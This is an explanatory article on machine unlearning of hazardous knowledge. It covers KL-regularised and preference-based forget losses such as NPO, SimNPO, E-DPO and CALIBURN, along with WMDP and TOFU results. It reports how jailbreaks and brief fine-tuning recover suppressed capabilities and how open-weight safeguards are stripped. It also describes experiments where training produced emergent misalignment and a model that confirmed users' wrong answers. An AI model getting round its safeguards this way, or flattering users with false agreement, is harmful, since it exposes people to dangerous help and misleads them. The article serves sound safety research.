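# Removing Harmful Capabilities from Language Models by Contrastive Distillation and KL Regularisation

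## What it means to remove a harmful capability

Contrastive distillation with KL regularisation is a family of training methods that aim to remove a harmful capability from a language model, such as the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, while preserving its other capabilities. The training pushes the model away from harmful text and towards safe text, or away from a harmful teacher model and towards a safe one. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of a copy frozen before the training began. Most of the research is described as machine unlearning, which means training a model further so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates interest in unlearning to about 2016, when experts took it up as a way to comply with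 the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law. Its use against dangerous knowledge is more recent, and researchers still dispute whether the training removes a capability from the network or only suppresses it.

### Probabilities, perplexity and KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes tiny as the answer gets longer, so researchers instead add the log-probabilities of the tokens to get the log-probability of the answer.

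Pretraining sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the scores. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data and has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

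Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller and more specific set of texts. It can change how a model answers and teach it new facts. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a base model with seven billion weights, on questions and answers about fictional authors. After five passes through the data, a score for the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Unlearning is also fine-tuning, with a loss (the quantity that training reduces) that falls as the model gets worse at something.

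Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

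KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions over the same tokens, say that of a reference model P and that of a newly trained model Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × log( P(t) / Q(t) )

Suppose the reference model gives the three tokens in a vocabulary probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01. With the reference model first, the three terms of the KL divergence are −0.093, 0.010 and 0.230, which sum to about 0.147 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With the new model first, the terms are 0.107, −0.010 and −0.023, which sum to only about 0.074 nats. The difference comes from the third token, which the new model has almost stopped producing. The formula weights each token by its probability under the model that comes first, so this tenfold drop gets a weight of 0.1 in the first calculation but only 0.01 in the second. A method's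 description therefore has to state the direction of its KL penalty.

### Outputs, tendencies and capabilities

A harmful output is a single piece of text, such as a working protocol for making a toxin. A tendency is the probability that the model produces such text in response to the prompts it receives in use. A capability is what a determined user can get from the model's weights with cleverer prompts, repeated sampling or a little further training. Training can change one of these without changing another. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand samples has a weak tendency, but a user who draws several thousand samples will probably get the answer.

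In the familiar case of refusal, a model may still have hazardous knowledge after unlearning but decline to answer, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Maini and colleagues raise the same problem for private facts. If a model abstains every time someone asks about a person, an observer cannot tell from its answers whether it still has the information.

A capability is suppressed when the model rarely produces the harmful output but the knowledge behind it can still be recovered from the weights. It is removed only when recovering it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. To tell which has happened, researchers run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the treated model briefly and record how fast the capability returns. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures relearning in fine-tuning tokens, counting how much medical text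 a model needs before it predicts such text as well as a model whose pretraining data included it. If a model that never had the capability needs ten million tokens and the treated model needs fifty thousand, the treatment has done little more than suppress the capability.

Researchers use "removal" and "suppression" in different ways. Bogen and colleagues define removal as erasing the influence of particular training data on the weights, and suppression as keeping certain content out of the outputs. The usual standard for removal in this sense is a new model trained without those data. A developer can meet it and still have a dangerous model, because a network generalises beyond the documents it has seen. For example, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model that has lost specific chemical synthesis pathways may rebuild them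 by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. They regard deleting identifiable data as the most viable use of unlearning, and controlling capabilities as much harder. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also separate the two aims, associating the removal of data influence with intellectual property and the removal of capabilities with safety.

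Classifications can also mislead, because a method intended to remove a capability may only suppress it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by what their designers intend. It places gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the harmful text badly, among the methods intended to remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, sorts methods by what the training achieves, using three levels: behavioural suppression, weakened internal representations and true removal. It places most gradient-based methods at the level of behavioural suppression, which does not contradict *SoK*'s classification by intent.

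*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and further fine-tuning on a related task restores the hidden capability with few examples. If unlearning works in the same way, a treated model will appear to lack the capability under ordinary questioning but regain it quickly with further training.

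### Why developers want removal

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users get round the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. If developers removed the harmful capability itself, a successful jailbreak would yield nothing. Li and colleagues make this argument for models that a company serves from its own machines, where the company can unlearn the hazardous knowledge before serving the model. They combine this with tiered access, in which vetted virologists or security professionals receive the original model and everyone else receives the unlearned one.

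A company that keeps its weights private can also filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. It loses most of that control if it publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes such a release as one-directional, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. The developer also can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered copy to many others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three ways to remove them: fine-tuning the model for a harmful application, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, or undoing the earlier safety training.

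Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that safeguards can also fail without an attacker, because fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can accidentally erode a model's refusals. If the model truly lacked the harmful capability, neither an attack nor an accidental loss of refusals would expose it.

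So far unlearning has not achieved that. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), adversaries have consistently reversed the effects of the best algorithms within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and techniques that resist fine-tuning for longer tend to damage general knowledge and fluency. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop people from retraining an open model on hazardous material.

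Removal would also do some harm if it worked, because much of the knowledge is dual-use. Facts about software vulnerabilities, for example, help people patch them as well as exploit them. Barez and colleagues therefore require that the model no longer exhibit or retain what the forget set demonstrates, and that its performance on unrelated tasks stay unaffected.

### The common loss

Those two conditions correspond to the two terms of the loss that most methods minimise:

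total loss = forget loss on the forget set + λ × retain loss on the retain set

The forget set holds the harmful examples, and the retain set holds the ordinary or safe ones. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If λ is too small, the model forgets more than the developer intended; if it is too large, the model remains likely to produce the harmful text. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still presents this two-term objective as the typical form and describes current methods as variations on the forget loss and on λ. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional third term that penalises the distance between the new model and the original.

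In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so each step makes the harmful text less probable. The loss does not specify what the model should output instead. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls such training untargeted, because nobody can predict how the model will respond to prompts from the forget set after training.

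A preference loss is a more controlled forget term. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a pair of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the term for the rejected answer. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs or its probabilities. Copying probabilities gives denser guidance because the student receives a target for every token in the vocabulary at each position of the text. Distillation is contrastive when the training signal comes from the difference between a harmful source and a safe one.

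The retain term is usually a KL penalty. In the version that Maini and colleagues tested, the program computes the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the original model and the model in training at each position of each text in the retain set, then averages over positions and texts. The original model's distribution comes first in the divergence, which is the direction that gave 0.147 in the example above. An alternative is to keep training on the retain set in the ordinary way, which rewards only the token that actually came next. The KL penalty also keeps the probabilities of the other tokens near their old values.

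These parts can be combined freely. *A Closer Look* compares seven pairings, including gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, each paired once with a KL penalty and once with ordinary training on the retain set. No single algorithm has the name of the whole family. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used the term "contrastive distillation" in the title of *RLCD*, a method that builds preference pairs from a model's answers to opposite prompts and uses a KL term to keep the trained model near its original distribution. They wanted to change a base model's tendencies by making its answers more harmless and helpful, not to delete its knowledge.

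### WMDP and TOFU

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes both as standard. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) gives the split as 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of bioweapons and the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to what the intruder does after gaining access.

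The public questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public list of dangerous facts would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and withheld any that their experts flagged as sensitive. Their models scored about as well on 122 withheld biosecurity questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public set tracks the private one. They take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score to mean that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to assemble the facts into a plan. Multiple-choice accuracy has other weaknesses as a measure of lost capability. To check how much other knowledge a model keeps, researchers commonly add MMLU, a test of roughly 14,000 questions in 57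 academic and professional subjects.

The same paper introduced RMU, an unlearning method that many later studies use for comparison. Like the losses above, RMU has a forget term and a weighted retain term, but it applies them to the network's internal activations instead of its token probabilities, so it is related to this family of methods but not part of it.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark that contains no dangerous information. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 writers from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. A typical question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in (historical fiction). The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 writers, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Questions about the remaining invented writers, real writers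 and general world facts test how much the unlearning damages the model's other knowledge.

Because the authors in TOFU are invented, the experimenter knows exactly where the model's information about them came from. Fine-tuning a second copy on the retain set alone therefore produces a comparison model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. Tests of real hazardous knowledge usually lack such a model. WMDP, for example, covers material scattered through the pretraining data of ordinary models, so a developer who wants a comparison model without that knowledge must filter the data and train a network again.

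## Theory of the KL penalty: what it keeps and what it leaves in place

The mathematics of a KL penalty is simplest in reinforcement learning, where a program gives each of the model's answers a score, called the reward, and training raises the average score. Developers use this method to train models on human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The scores are reliable only for answers similar to those of the reference model, and without the penalty the model may give the same high-scoring answer every time.

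### The optimum of a penalised reward

For a given prompt, let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y, new(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new‖ref) = Σ new(y) × [ r(y) − β log( new(y) / ref(y) ) ]

where β is the price of moving away from the reference. To find the best possible new model, define a target distribution:

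target(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( target(y)/ref(y) ) + β log Z. After substituting this for the reward, the reference probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(new‖target)

The first term does not depend on the new model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the new model equals the target.

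*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this identity to compare training methods, since reward minus penalty measures how far a model is from the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The formula is the same whatever the source of the reward, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to human preferences and to automatic checks of correctness.

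Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 20% of the time, and harmful answers get a reward of −1 while all others get 0. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the harmful share by exp(−1), or 0.368, which gives 0.0736. The weight of the other answers stays at 0.8, so Z is 0.8736 and the new harmful share is 0.0736/0.8736, or 8.4%. With β = 0.2, the factor is exp(−5), or 0.0067, and the harmful share falls to 0.17%.

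The share never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, but a β of about 0.08 brings it down to one in a million. However, a low β also magnifies errors in the reward. If the scoring program gives one ordinary answer 0.1 too much, then relative to answers that deserve the same score, that answer becomes 11% more likely at β = 1 and about 3.5 times as likely at β = 0.08.

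Answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. At β = 1, every harmless answer in the example becomes 1.14 times as likely, so the model keeps its range of phrasings. *RL with KL penalties* explains in this way why models stay fluent and diverse under the penalty. The harmful answers also keep their proportions, so the most likely harmful answer before training is still the most likely harmful answer afterwards.

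The formula describes the probabilities of answers, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same probabilities. So even if the harmful share were exactly zero, the capability could be either suppressed or removed. To distinguish the two, experimenters can train a model to match the outputs of one that was never trained on the harmful data, then measure how quickly the matched model relearns the capability.

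### Two places for the penalty

The preference loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) contains the KL penalty implicitly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the probabilities of the new model and the reference. Z cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate scoring model or KL term. Its β is the same as above.

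The retain term of an unlearning loss is instead an explicit penalty on the retain set, which does not include the prompts that produce the harmful answers. The implicit penalty compares the models on those prompts, so it limits how far the probabilities of the harmful answers fall. If the forget loss is gradient ascent, nothing in the combined forget and retain loss stops the harmful text's probability from continuing to fall, so the example with 8.4% does not apply.

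In practice, an explicit penalty can still obstruct forgetting, because the same weights serve both kinds of text. In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to try to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests from Zephyr 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Without a retain term, the WMDP biology score fell from 63.7% to 24.7%, but MMLU also fell, from 58.1% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. With a KL penalty on a retain set, MMLU only fell to 57.3%, but the biology score only fell to 62.8%, so the penalty also preserved almost all the knowledge that the training was supposed to remove. A smaller λ might have given a better compromise, although Yang and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the best.

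### The two directions

The optimum above comes from KL(new‖reference), often called reverse KL, which averages over answers that the new model gives. This suits reinforcement learning, which already samples answers from the new model. A retain term can use either direction of KL, because both models' full distributions are available at every token.

Forward KL, or KL(reference‖new), heavily penalises the new model for no longer predicting tokens that the reference predicted. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the new model gives it zero, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only 0.105 nats if the other tokens absorb the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities. Reverse KL heavily penalises the new model for producing tokens that the reference almost never produced. If the earlier three-token example is reversed, so that the third token rises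 from 1% to 10%, reverse KL is 0.147 nats and forward KL is 0.074.

Forward KL therefore suits a developer who is mainly worried about lost knowledge, and reverse KL suits one who is worried that the model will start writing strange text. The choice hardly matters for small changes. When one token drops from 10% to 9% and another rises from 70% to 71%, forward KL is 0.00061 and reverse KL is 0.00059. The choice becomes important once the forget loss has pushed the model some way from its reference.

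Unlearning papers differ in the order in which they write the two models in the KL retain term. Maini and colleagues put the original model first (forward KL), and *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the standard choice. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) also uses forward KL, because it forces the new model to cover everything the original could produce. But *SEPS* (2025) puts the new model first, as do Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) in *Multilingual Amnesia*. Yang and colleagues also put the new model first in *CALIBURN*, although they credit the formula to Maini and colleagues, who put the original first. Some of these differences may be notation errors, so two results labelled "with KL" may or may not come from the same loss.

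Both directions of the KL divergence can grow without limit. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaces them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Its gradients are also smaller than those of KL, so one badly predicted token has less influence on an update.

### The text the penalty covers

The retain term is computed only on the retain texts, so it does not penalise changes in the new model's behaviour on other text, however large. Because the same weights process all text, the penalty often preserves behaviour on similar text as well, but the formula does not guarantee this.

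Farashah and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite national stereotypes. Without a KL term on other questions, the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated queries. They prevented this by computing the penalty on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions about common misconceptions. *Large Language Model Unlearning* also uses TruthfulQA as its ordinary text when training a model away from harmful answers, because the harmful data has the same question-and-answer format.

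*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, studied the related problem of teaching a model something from narrow training data without changing its behaviour elsewhere. It compared the KL penalty with other ways of using a dataset to protect that behaviour. The protective data amounted to less than a quarter of the training data and covered only some of the situations where the behaviour might change.

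Azarbal and colleagues first experimented with Qwen3-8B and a dataset of harmful medical advice. Training on such data can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise, as a controlled test of whether a change can be kept narrow. To protect the model's other behaviour, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A second language model graded the trained model's answers from 0 to 100. The threshold for an aligned answer was 80, because the original model never scored below that.

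Mixing the protective examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but weakened the medical behaviour the model was supposed to learn. The KL penalty and DPO achieved the best combinations of the two, though neither avoided the trade-off. Azarbal and colleagues add that an independent group using the same medical data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing.

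KL and mixing gave different results on the same examples, whose protective answers came from an existing dataset rather than from the reference model. On text sampled from the reference, the average training loss equals KL(reference‖new) plus a constant, so ordinary training and a forward KL penalty push the weights in the same direction on average. Replying to a reader who raised this point, Azarbal and colleagues explained that mixing taught the model the dataset's habits, while the KL penalty kept it consistent with the reference. They acknowledged that some of the answers were not well aligned in themselves and only looked good next to the rejected ones. A fairer comparison would use answers sampled from the reference, which they had not yet tried.

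In the second experiment, they trained a Gemma model with about two billion weights to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at arithmetic, including modular arithmetic, which was not in the data, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. The protective data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

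Here the KL penalty was promising, but the best balance came from gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that conflicts with the protective data. This result is uncertain because the error bars over six training runs were wide. The topic of the protective data also mattered, since only corrections about greatest common divisors, not those on more distant topics, stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors.

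Azarbal and colleagues examined this dependence on topic in a toy task, where a Gemma model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. They then retrained it to swap the colours when the trigger word named a positive emotion. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category repaired the answers for that word but usually did little for the rest of its category. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, even with more data. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, the knowledge closest to it, such as ordinary virology, will need the most retain data. This is an extrapolation from small models and behavioural tests, and both main experiments used data with a bias that a person could easily spot.

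### The choice of reference

The reference is usually a copy of the original model, so it contains the unwanted knowledge as well as the useful knowledge. This may do little harm when the penalty applies to retain text, because the copy then supplies targets only for ordinary text. But in a preference loss, the copy also supplies the starting probabilities of the harmful answers.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) centre their account of jailbreaks on the argument that the KL term keeps every harmful answer of the reference model among the new model's possible answers, even if its probability is close to zero. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can reword a prompt will probably find a successful jailbreak. The attacker's chances improve when harmful answers far outnumber safe ones and when rewording can shift the model's probabilities further.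 But the proof assumes that safety training does not eliminate the harmful answers learned in pretraining, so it cannot show that this knowledge must survive. To support the assumption, they cite earlier experiments that extracted harmful answers just by changing the token sampling method.

Their remedy changes the reference only for harmful prompts, where the loss compares the new model's answer with the reference model's answer to a safer version of the prompt. The simplest safer version adds the prefix "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards". In the formula for the optimum, ref(y) is then the reference model's probability of y given the prefixed prompt. If the prefix lowers the harmful share in the example from 20% to 2%, then β = 1 leaves 0.75% instead of 8.4%. The DPO version of the method is called E-DPO.

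Su and colleagues also claim that this erases any harmful answer that the prefixed reference cannot give. That would be true if the reference gave the answer a probability of exactly zero, but a softmax gives every token some probability, so in real models the change lowers the answer's starting probability without erasing it. The change also makes the reference a kind of teacher. With a fixed prefix, the method combines preference training with context distillation, in which a student learns to answer without a prompt the way its teacher answers with one.

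They tested E-DPO on a seven-billion-weight Mistral model, which *Breaking Jailbreaks*, a summary of the work, identifies as Mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the training prompts from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and they added the prefix to those rated 6 or higher. The table gives the average success rate across 11 kinds of attack, on HarmBench and on the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. MT-Bench scores helpfulness out of 10.

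| Model | HarmBench attacks | AdvBench attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.47% | 40.09% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 42.00% | 28.40% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 36.95% | 20.89% | 6.6 |

These figures come from the best of four prefixes. Averaged over all four, the HarmBench rate was about 39.5%, and the weakest prefix had a rate of 28.98% on AdvBench, slightly worse than DPO. The benefit also depended on treating harmful prompts differently from others. When Su and colleagues added the best prefix to every training prompt, the HarmBench rate rose to 43.27%, higher than with ordinary DPO. E-DPO makes harmful answers less frequent, but more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded by changing only the prompt, with no retraining.

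*CALIBURN* removes the fixed reference. Yang and colleagues object to NPO's use of it to set how strongly to suppress each harmful answer. NPO bases this on the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so the ratio is 1 for every answer, whether the model is nearly certain of it or hardly ever gives it. As the model moves away from the reference, the ratio becomes a poorer guide to what still needs forgetting.

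*CALIBURN* uses the model's current confidence instead. If the model gives a harmful token the probability p, the loss compares p with 1 − p, and the token's gradient gets the weight

β × p^β / ( p^β + (1 − p)^β )

β controls how sharply the weight rises with confidence. With β = 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.98, while one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.024. Training therefore does little more to lower the probability of tokens that the model has mostly stopped predicting. This limits the damage done by unrestrained gradient ascent and doesn't require a retain set.

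*CALIBURN* lowered the score on the WMDP biology test from 63.7% to 28.4%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 51.4%. This loss of almost seven points is considerable, but far smaller than the loss from gradient ascent without a retain set, which reduced MMLU to 25.3%. A KL penalty on retain data prevented most of the MMLU loss in a second experiment, in which Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Harry Potter books. *CALIBURN* alone reduced the model's score on a test of its knowledge of the books from 40.0 to 2.3 and lowered MMLU from 60.5% to 52.2%. With the KL penalty, the knowledge score fell to zero and MMLU stayed at 59.5%.

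They also trained on 132 questions and answers about the books to test which parts of the method mattered. The full method lowered the knowledge score to 0.7. Replacing 1 − p with a fixed reference lowered it only to 21.2, which supports their criticism of the static copy. When they kept the new comparison but applied it to whole answers instead of single tokens, the score stayed at 35.0, so working token by token contributed at least as much. To test whether the knowledge was still accessible, they used a role-play prompt that discouraged refusals, and the model still did not reveal it. This is evidence that the model was not simply refusing, but the test does not measure how quickly the knowledge would return with further training.

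## Preference losses: how they push harmful text down, and their benchmark results

A forget loss has to make harmful text less likely without damaging the model's other abilities. *CALIBURN* tries to do this by giving each token less weight as it becomes less likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest forget loss, has no such weighting, and its failures shaped the design of most later losses.

### Why gradient ascent does not stop

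Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next. Gradient ascent minimises log p instead. The gradient of log p with respect to the token's score is 1 − p. In ordinary training p rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks and the updates get smaller. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the gradient grows, from 0.1 when the model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.9 to 0.999 when the probability is 0.001. Training therefore pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped producing. Since log p has no minimum, the loss can keep falling for as long as training runs.

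The weights that produce these scores also produce ordinary text, so pushing the scores down further damages that text too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget some of the invented writers in TOFU, and the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero. Its forget quality, which measures how closely it resembles a model never trained on those writers, rose briefly and then fell, because a model that never saw those writers would not write gibberish.

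On the task of forgetting 1% of the writers, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in where the peak fell across tasks, so their results don't tell a developer when to stop training on a new task.

### From DPO to NPO

A loss that slows down by itself follows from DPO, which expresses an answer's reward as β log( new(y)/ref(y) ) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO also makes an assumption about how people choose between two answers. The probability that they prefer answer w to answer l is σ( reward(w) − reward(l) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The shared term cancels, and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

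DPO loss = −log σ( β log( new(w)/ref(w) ) − β log( new(l)/ref(l) ) )

A forget set contains only answers of the second kind, the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the term for w. If "ratio" stands for new(l)/ref(l), the harmful answer's probability now divided by its probability at the start, and a factor of 2/β sets the scale, the result is

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log ratio ) = (2/β) log( 1 + ratio^β )

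This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2 × ratio^β / ( 1 + ratio^β )

The ratio starts at 1, so the weight does too, and NPO's first step is identical to a gradient ascent step. Once the harmful answer is a tenth as likely as it was, the weight is 0.18 for β = 1 and 0.89 for β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, ratio^β approaches 1 whatever the ratio is, so the weight also approaches 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

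A β of 0.1 is typical for NPO. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, searched between 0.05 and 0.2 when they ran NPO on TOFU. Values this small still reduce the weight as an answer becomes less likely, because the ratio refers to the whole answer, whose probability is a product over its tokens. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to a half when the answer has become 3^10, or about 59,000, times less likely. For a 20-token answer, this is a factor of only 1.73 per token, which would lower an average token probability from 0.9 to 0.52.

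Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in two-class logistic regression, NPO moves away from the original model more slowly than gradient ascent does. This model is far simpler than a language model, and the theorem covers only training by gradient descent on the forget loss alone. It assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, that the inputs and starting weights are bounded in size, and that the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. Under these conditions, the change in the model's scores on the forget examples grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

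If all constants are set to one, a thousand steps of gradient ascent move the model 100 times as far as ten steps do, while a thousand steps of NPO move it about 2.9 times as far as ten. NPO still has no stopping point. The right-angle assumption also removes most of the interference between examples, and that interference is a large part of the trouble in a language model. Evidence that NPO spares other abilities therefore has to come from experiments.

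### NPO on TOFU

The first such experiments used the TOFU tasks of forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the writers. TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer correct answers to wrong ones. A value above 0.05 means that the difference between the models is not statistically significant. At 5%, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set did so while keeping most of the model's utility, an average of its scores on the remaining questions. Gradient ascent failed at both sizes, even with a KL penalty on the retain set. Its later collapse did not affect these results, because Zhang and colleagues compared each method at the epoch of its best forget quality.

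The NPO researchers expected the retain term to protect utility, and were surprised that it also improved forgetting. Forget quality rose as the term's weight increased from 0 to 2, then declined between 2 and 5. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO disturbs the facts in it. The model would then give fluent wrong answers about a writer, like a model that had never heard of that writer. With a retain weight of 5 for forgetting half of the writers and 12 for forgetting 90%, NPO passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on both tasks, with utility above 0.55.

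The KL divergence from the original model on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. Some earlier methods tried to maximise this divergence. That now looks like a mistake, because a model can diverge widely from the original on harmful prompts simply by writing nonsense.

### SimNPO and the case against the reference

*Simplicity Prevails*, which shares three authors with the NPO paper, attributes NPO's remaining errors to the reference model. *CALIBURN* later made the same objection. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan and colleagues call the problem reference-model bias and demonstrate it in two ways.

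First, they split the 5% task's forget set in half by answer length. After NPO, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer answers and 0.58 on the shorter ones. The probability of a long answer is a product of more factors, so its ratio falls faster. In their rough analysis, the number of steps needed to unlearn an answer is inversely proportional to its length.

The other experiment varied memorisation by fine-tuning a model on the retain set and only half of the forget set, then trying to unlearn both halves. NPO scored 0.00 on the half the model had memorised and 0.47 on the half it had never seen, so most of the forgetting happened on the half where the model had little to forget.

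Deleting the reference from NPO's weight would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. Their method, SimNPO, replaces the ratio with the average log-probability per token. This idea comes from SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference. For an answer of n tokens,

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/n) log new(y) − γ )

where γ is an optional margin that worked best at zero. The average negative log-probability is the logarithm of the perplexity, so with γ = 0 the weight on the gradient can be written as

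weight = (1/n) × 2 / ( 1 + perplexity^β )

With β = 2, SimNPO gives a weight of 0.90/n to an answer of length n that the model predicts almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.1. An answer with a perplexity of 4 gets 0.12/n. Training therefore concentrates from the first step on answers the model can still recite, and the factor 1/n offsets the advantage of long answers. In the memorisation experiment, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves.

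The table shows Fan and colleagues' results for forgetting 10% of the TOFU writers with Llama-2-7B-chat and for unlearning biology from Zephyr-7B-beta. The retain term was ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 65% | 59% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | below 0.001 | 0.54 | – | – |
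| Training on "I don't know" | below 0.001 | 0.54 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.55 | 26% | 44% |
| SimNPO | 0.45 | 0.62 | 26% | 48% |
| RMU | – | – | 32% | 57% |

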